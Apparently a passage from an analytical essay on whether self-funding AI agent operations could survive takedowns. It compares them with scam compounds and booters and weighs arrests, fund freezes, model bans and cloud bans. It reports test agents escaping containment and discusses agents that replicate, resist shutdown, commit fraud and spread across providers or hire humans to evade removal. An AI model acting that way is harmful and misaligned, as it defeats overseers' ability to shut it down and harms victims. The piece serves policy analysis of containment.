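*d* is probably low for a small and careful operation. The test wallet case took three months to surface even though OpenAI held the logs. OpenAI also said nothing publicly about the German wiki until Reuters reported it in September, more than two months after the editing stopped. An agent doing honest freelance work would have no victims to complain about it, and the victims of an agent committing fraud would probably assume that a person had cheated them, as might the police.

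Disclosure rules don't help much here. Nolan notes that no American law required OpenAI to report these incidents. The European Union's AI Act does require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. But someone who anonymously launches an agent using a freely downloadable model is unlikely to report anything.

One such operation could plausibly have stayed hidden, but the lack of confirmed cases is evidence against there being dozens. If each has a 20% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that all stay hidden is about 11% for ten operations and about 1% for twenty.

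The lack of public reports is also stronger evidence against agents that have survived a determined removal effort than against operations nobody has noticed. If an agent has survived such an effort, the person or company that tried to remove it knows something about it. They might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, believe that they succeeded, or record the operation as an ordinary human gang that came back. But at least one outsider has a reason to report it, which isn't true of an agent quietly selling blog posts.

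Some people who launch agents would announce a success. The people behind Spore.fun, OpenLife and the "owner died" experiment all publicised their results, even when these were modest. Ball says he has met people who intend to release self-sovereign agents, some of them as a kind of performance art, and performance artists usually want an audience. The lack of announced successes is mainly evidence about hobbyists, artists and companies, because a criminal with a profitable agent has good reason to stay silent.

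There has also been very little time for a survivor to appear. Based on the freelance figures, agents could plausibly cover their costs only from late 2026. An operation that became profitable then would still have to attract attention, survive a serious attempt to remove it, and be identified as the work of agents. Those steps have often taken years for human operations.

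## Arguments over which measures would stop an agent operation

No surviving agent operation has been documented, so the dispute over how to stop one rests mostly on argument. Some writers expect agents that nobody can switch off. Sceptics think companies and police would keep such agents few and poor. A third possible view is that little about the problem is new, because human networks already outlast arrests and bans. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of success, which could mean preventing agent operations altogether, ending a particular one, or only limiting the harm it does.

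### The case that nobody could stop them

Dean Ball argued in September 2026 that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, partly because customers will pay for many of the abilities such agents need. Businesses, for example, want agents that can work for weeks and adapt when something breaks. An agent with a long task also has a reason to protect its money and computing power, since losing them would end the work. Ball doesn't expect safer models to prevent such agents, because nobody can impose a solution on every AI company.

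Ball expects groups of agents that combine models from several companies and rent from dozens of cloud providers, which would make them extremely difficult to dismantle. Their main limit would be cost. Most software costs almost nothing to copy, but every copy of a large language model needs processors and electricity for as long as it runs. He also expects competition to push pay for ordinary online work down to subsistence, which would draw some agents into crime. He is unsure whether there will be few such agents or a vast number.

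Ball's claim that such agents will exist is easier to defend than the claim that any particular group would survive. Many of the booters seized in 2022 never returned, but small new ones kept appearing afterward.

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains how a court or company might be unable to intervene against an agent. It defines "infrastructural hardness" as how strongly the technology beneath an agent resists being stopped. An agent on an ordinary cloud server has little infrastructural hardness, however clever it is, because the cloud company can shut it down. An agent has much more if it alone holds its keys, runs in sealed processors belonging to many independent owners, and pays through a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain.

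They divide this arrangement into six layers and argue that nobody ends up responsible, because the operators of each layer have good reasons not to answer for the layers above. The last column of the table adds what someone could still do.

| Layer | Why nobody there answers for the agent | What somebody could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and data centres | Owners carry traffic without regard to its content | Cut the power or hand over machines |
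| Internet protocols | Networks route encrypted data by address | Disconnect a known address |
| Blockchain | Operators process every valid transaction | Change the rules, if enough of them agree |
| Market for computing power | Machine owners can't see what they are running | Unplug a machine or leave the market |
| Sealed processor | The manufacturer can't look inside remotely | Stop vouching for the chip's security |
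| Agent | It isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue or jail it | Cut off its model, if a company supplies it |

Hu and Rong acknowledge that an agent remains vulnerable to a failure at any layer. A defender therefore needs to find only one layer where somebody can act, although acting there may also harm many innocent customers. They write that even the original developers of Spore.fun, their best example, can't terminate its agents, but their earlier case study describes the developers' kill switch.

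A blockchain can be changed to stop a program running on it, but this is far too disruptive to do for every troublesome agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites the case of The DAO, a rogue program that the Ethereum network halted in 2016 through a disputed change to the entire network.

The same paper argues that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but can't die, because anyone who refills its wallet, even decades later, can revive it. That may be true of a simple program stored on the blockchain, but an agent that relies on a language model would also need its model and accounts, which might be gone by then. The paper is a work of speculative design in which the writers played both regulators and attackers with help from language models, so it can suggest how controls might fail but can't show how often they would.

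In November 2026 Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a study warning about what he calls sovereign agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had each disclosed that summer that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to CNAS's *Reports*. Hayum calls those agents "persistent". A sovereign agent would also obtain computing power, copy itself and resist shutdown, according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian account of the study. An agent might behave this way because somebody told it to survive, because its task never ends, or because it concludes that surviving is the best way to finish its task.

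The headline of Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) is stronger than the argument it reports. Hayum warns that shutdown would become impossible if the agents managed to build resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, but whether they could do so is disputed.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3) and elsewhere, uses the phrase "unstoppable autonomous agents" but treats which threats are realistic as a question for research. It notes that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only" and calls for more rigorous cost comparisons between decentralised AI services and ordinary ones.

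In the earlier worked example, a copy earned $30 a day and cost $24 a day to run. If hosting that was harder to shut down raised the running cost by a quarter, to $30, the copy would have no surplus to pay for replacements. An agent might therefore have to choose between being hard to remove and replacing the copies it loses.

### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics accept that somebody could build such an agent, but expect it to operate at the margins of society, constantly resisting attempts to find and remove it. An agent in hiding can hardly advertise, borrow or sign long contracts as an ordinary company does, and every extra copy leaves more payments and network traffic for others to notice. Sceptics also think it is easier to stop an agent from paying for computing power than from committing the crimes that fund it.

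This argument is stronger against criminal agents than against law-abiding ones. The host and the police have a reason to act against an agent that steals, but a host has less reason to remove one that pays on time and breaks no law, even if the host suspects that no person controls it. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* claims that no regulation in force addresses an agent that funds and replicates itself.

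In the worked example, each copy has to earn its $24 daily running cost plus $20 times the daily takedown rate to keep the number of copies steady. Suppose hosts remove 2% of honest copies a day and 50% of criminal ones. An honest copy then needs $24.40 a day and a criminal one $34, so crime has to bring in almost $10 a day more per copy to make up for the extra removals. Some frauds would easily earn that much. The rates are invented, but they show that the higher profits Ball expects from crime have to be weighed against the attention it attracts.

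Qu and colleagues answer the sceptics by saying that centralised control affects "prevalence, not existence", and that even a few agents could matter, as early malware and botnets did. Both sides may be right, since a few short-lived agent operations would fit both the sceptics' prediction and Qu and colleagues' claim. But the existence of agents somewhere is weak evidence about whether a particular operation will come back after it is removed, and the sceptics have the better argument so far on that narrower question.

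Hayum's recommendations partly reconcile these arguments. He wants the United States to plan for the possibility that prevention fails, and to limit what sovereign agents could do in that case. By that standard, an agent operation that survived with hardly any money or customers would count as contained, much like an influence operation that keeps posting but reaches almost nobody.

### Human networks as the comparison

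One argument that agents would add little is that human operations already survive well. Slow rebuilding did not hold back Doppelganger or the booters that returned, so faster rebuilding would have helped them little. Scam compounds with official protection and troll farms with state sponsors would gain even less from agents, because they already have backing that most operations lack.

However, this reasoning applies mainly to operations that already survive. Agents might make little difference to the most durable human operations but keep many small ones running that now close when their owners get scared or lose interest.

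### Arrest

An agent can't go to prison, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it, but police can still arrest the person who launched it, anyone who knowingly hosts it and the helpers it hires. Hu and Rong argue that punishing the humans who deployed an agent may not stop it. That is right if the launcher has kept no control, but a launcher who shares the agent's wallet or can shut it down may have to hand over that control after an arrest. The launcher's computer may also contain the agent's code, which would show investigators what to look for elsewhere.

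Arresting a member of a human network may remove something nobody else has. Chen Zhi, for example, personally kept his group's wallet recovery phrases and bribe ledgers. An agent operation can give each copy everything it needs, so it might have no member whose loss would do as much damage. Arrest is therefore less useful once the agents are running, and more of the law's effect has to come before launch.

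ITWeb observes that the answer under existing law is always to find the deployer. CNAS wants to hold people who develop and launch sovereign agents liable for the harm they cause, according to *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Novosti. If such a rule applied only to people who still controlled an agent when it did harm, a launcher could avoid liability by giving up control, which would make the agent harder to stop.

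Qu and colleagues see a similar danger in giving agents full legal personhood, because makers could then blame their agents. They suggest a limited legal status under which a court could fine an agent or require it to carry insurance, while anyone who materially enabled or benefited from it could remain liable. This would work best for agents with known assets and identifiable makers. Companies and hobbyists would probably heed the penalties, but an anonymous fraudster who already risks prison has less reason to.

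### Raids on hardware

A raid on an agent operation targets the hardware it runs on. If the agents rent their servers, police may not need a raid, because the company that owns the machines can switch them off. Ball notes that, if all else had failed, somebody could have unplugged the computers running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

If the operation has its own hardware, somebody has to install it, pay for the electricity and replace broken parts. A raid may therefore lead police to a person as well as a machine, but it may produce less evidence than a raid on a compound. FBI agents searched thousands of phones and hard drives from Shunda Park, whereas a sealed processor is designed to keep its owner, and presumably the police, from reading what is inside.

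Agents would also avoid the kind of border crossing that led to the arrest of Shunda's alleged managers, because a copy can start in another country without anybody travelling there. The copy would still need a machine and an account there, but police would lose the chance to stop it on the way.

### Seizure of domains and money

An agent could replace a seized domain quickly, so money is a more promising target. Qu and colleagues propose freezing or seizing an agent's funds. Although they point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level, somebody may still be able to freeze the coins it holds.

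The company that issues a stablecoin, such as the dollar-pegged USDT, can typically freeze the coins at a given address. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* expects control of ownerless agents to shift to issuers and other outside services that the agents deal with. Issuers would freeze an agent's coins, websites would delist it and data services would refuse it, which the paper compares to quarantine.

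The lasting fall in the use of Tornado Cash after the American sanctions is the best evidence that quarantine can work. An agent's suppliers might also stay away if a government added the agent's wallet to a sanctions list. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that guidance from 2013 classifies companies that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, so American authorities could also turn to these regulated businesses.

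Investigators can freeze an agent's funds only if they know which address belongs to it, and a currency such as bitcoin has no issuer they can ask for a freeze. The amount frozen may also be small compared with the money that passes through the operation, as it was with the marketplace Xinbi.

Even so, a freeze could hurt a self-funding agent operation more than a human one. Prince Group allegedly kept running without $15 billion of its bitcoin because money was still coming in. A scam compound can also force its captives to work without pay, but a cloud company usually won't run a server for long without payment. An agent that lost its reserves during a week when it earned little might stop unless someone else paid the bill.

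### Bans on models, servers and accounts

If all copies of an agent use the same provider's model, a ban by that provider would make them all fail together. The human cases have no close equivalent, because no company can take away the skills of every worker in a scam compound.

An agent banned from closed models could switch to an openly published one, which nobody can recall. It might earn less, even if open models are only four months behind the best closed ones, the low end of the estimates mentioned earlier. In the four months from July to November 2026, the leading agent's expected income on the Remote Labor Index rose from about $100 to $261 per job at the mean price, before costs. The comparison is rough, because November's leader was far ahead of its rivals and an open model may be cheaper to run. Still, a ban could make a profitable agent unprofitable even with all its copies intact.

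The clearest policy disagreement is over open models. Novosti reports that CNAS wants the United States to lead an international effort to limit their release. Ball thinks that banning them wouldn't solve the problem, and that people may need more of them for self-defence. New limits couldn't remove models that people have already downloaded, but they could preserve the gap between those models and the best closed ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much defenders would also lose, which neither side has measured.

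Cloud bans are most effective when companies act together. If an operation divided its copies evenly among 12 providers and ten of them removed every copy on the same day, one-sixth would remain. At the worked example's net growth rate of 0.1 a day, the operation would return to its old size in about 18 days, provided that the other two providers had room for more copies and took no action. If they also acted, or if the agents ran out of money first, it would not recover. Coordination would be harder across the dozens of providers Ball mentions, but the operation would also have to open, pay for and maintain dozens of accounts.

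Qu and colleagues propose, among other preventive measures, monitoring for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power. This could catch an operation that had spread widely, but ordinary companies also use software to rent servers, so false alarms are likely. A provider that closes the wrong account may lose a good customer. The group of public and private bodies that Hayum proposes might help if it let providers compare suspicious accounts, because several weak signs together are more convincing than one.

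Locking agents out of one system can also send them to another. ITWeb reports that after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents on 13 July, they turned back to OpenAI's own systems and continued until 19 July.

An agent banned from a platform loses its audience as well as its account. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and supporters launched a related token that briefly reached a value of $1 billion. But Hu and Rong note that its X account was a single point of failure because X could have suspended it. Truth Terminal would have kept its bitcoin after a ban, but it might have lost the fame that attracted the money.

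### Copying against protection

Agents' greatest advantage is that a new copy starts with the same information and skills as the one it replaces. Scam bosses have to recruit workers, move them and teach them the scripts, and Prigozhin's troll farm needed people who could write for foreign readers. An agent operation could replace half its agents as fast as it could pay for computing power. It also has no workers who might run away, talk to a journalist or demand wages.

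Copies of one model share its weaknesses, though. If a message tricks one copy into revealing that it is an agent, the same message may well work on the others. Human workers make different mistakes, so they are harder to catch with a single test. If a group used several models, its agents would share fewer weaknesses, but the group would have to make the models work together and might have to use some that earn less.

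Human networks have advantages that software can't copy:

- Bribed officials can warn them of a raid or make sure that it never happens.
- A state sponsor can pay the bills when an operation has no income.
- People with legal identities can open accounts, sign leases and own companies.
- Trusted partners can send customers to a new address or extend credit after a loss.

These advantages may well matter more than fast copying. In the population model, halving the takedown rate lowers the ratio of takedown to replication as much as doubling the replication rate does. But faster replication costs money for every new copy and doesn't help against a failure that all the copies share, which protection can prevent. When a bribed police chief stops a raid, for example, the compound keeps all its workers, however quickly the owners could have replaced them.

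Agents are better than protected human networks at surviving frequent, small and independent removals, such as account bans on a social network, but worse at surviving rare events that could end the whole operation.

### Buying or hiring what is missing

An agent with money might buy some of the advantages it lacks. ITWeb makes this argument most directly, claiming that everything a self-sovereign agent needs is already for sale. On this view, turning a misbehaving test agent into one that nobody can switch off would require purchases but no new research.

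ITWeb's argument is convincing about wallets and computing power, but less so about revenue. An organisation can buy a tool for receiving payments, but not customers who will keep paying more than the agent costs. Replication takes skill as well as a server, and the published tests found agents weak at the later stages. In ITWeb's scenario, "people with signing authority" make the purchases, so the argument supports the claim that an existing company might be able to assemble such an agent. That is easier than an agent with no legal identity doing it alone.

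An agent could fill some of the gaps by hiring people. Qu and colleagues describe an online platform where agents can already hire humans for physical tasks, and worry that an agent might recruit people for crimes such as drug distribution. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* imagines agents hiring people to stand in for the human owner that a future law requires. It draws on legal research about an agent that divides a crime into small jobs, so that no worker knows enough to be guilty.

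Such workers would be hard to convict, but they can still endanger the operation by telling police what they did, who paid them and where they went. If an agent uses 20 helpers and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. Warnings like Britain's advertisements about booters might raise that figure, because helpers who don't know they are assisting a crime may change their minds when they find out.

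Helpers can also cheat. If an account is in a helper's name, he may be able to take the money in it, and an agent with no legal standing can't sue him. A scam boss can deter theft with guards or a reputation for violence, while an agent could withhold future payments. That works only if the helper expects those payments to be worth more than what he can steal today.

Corrupt officials' protection would probably be the hardest thing for an agent to buy. An official needs to believe that whoever pays the bribe will keep quiet, and an agent that logs its messages would be hard to trust. The agent could pay a human fixer to arrange the bribe, but then it would depend on a person who could keep the money or go to the police. A state might adopt and protect a useful agent operation, but the operation would then depend on its sponsor, much as Doppelganger does.

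Hiring people makes an agent more capable but removes some of the safety of having no staff. An agent that pays people to hold accounts, look after hardware and bribe officials has most of the weak points of a human gang, although it needs far fewer people.

### A launcher who restarts the agents

A mixed operation falls between a human gang and a fully independent agent. The agents do the daily work, while a human launcher keeps the code and some money, opens new accounts after each takedown and restarts the agents. This still counts as an agent operation, since nobody directs the daily work, and it could appear much sooner than a fully independent one. Agents seem to need people most for identity checks, which the launcher can handle.

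Launchers also have a financial reason to keep control of their agents, because it lets them keep the profits. Qu and colleagues argue that greater independence could be profitable, because an agent that relies less on any one platform loses less when that platform suspends it. But a launcher can use several platforms without giving up control, so somebody who wants a steady income has little reason to give it up completely.

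A launcher who stays to restart the agents can keep them running much longer. In the earlier example, a shared failure came after 100 days of running and a restart took ten days. If those times are averages, police take an average of two years to catch the launcher, and the arrest stops every copy immediately, the agents would run for an average of about 660 days in total, compared with 100 days if the launcher had walked away at the start. With these failure and restart times, walking away would lengthen the operation's life only if police would otherwise catch the launcher in less than about 109 days on average.

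If shared failures happened once every three years on average, the launcher's arrest after two years would be the greater danger, and independent agents would instead last longer. Full independence is therefore most useful to an operation that is already very hard to stop in other ways. These failure times are invented, but arrests can take a long time. Chen's group was allegedly profiting from fraud more than seven years before Cambodia arrested him.

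Some people would launch independent agents anyway, because an artist or an ideologue may care more about releasing an agent than about its profits. A mixed operation could also become independent by accident, such as when its owner dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* imagines a son who has his father's death certificate, will and a court order but can't stop the father's agent from trading. How long the agent kept trading would depend on how often it had needed the father's help.

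For the next few years, the mixed case, in which agents still rely on some human help, seems much more plausible than full independence. The known experiments already look like this, since people repaired Spore.fun's launch system and created accounts for OpenLife's agents. A mixed operation would probably resemble a booter with automated staff more than a scam compound. One person launching agents might do what now takes dozens of workers, so there would be fewer people to arrest or turn into witnesses, but losing that person would hurt the operation more.

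Arresting the person who launched the agents is useful if they need that person to restart them after a serious failure, especially when it is combined with other measures. If companies close the accounts while the launcher stays free, the agents may be back within days. If police only arrest the launcher, agents that can run alone may continue until their next serious failure, but the launcher can't restart them afterwards. Doing both removes the running copies and the person who would replace them. The few ransomware cases that combined an arrest with a server takedown offer some support for this, though those gangs had human staff. Police would also have to find out whether anyone else had a copy of the code and enough money to start again.
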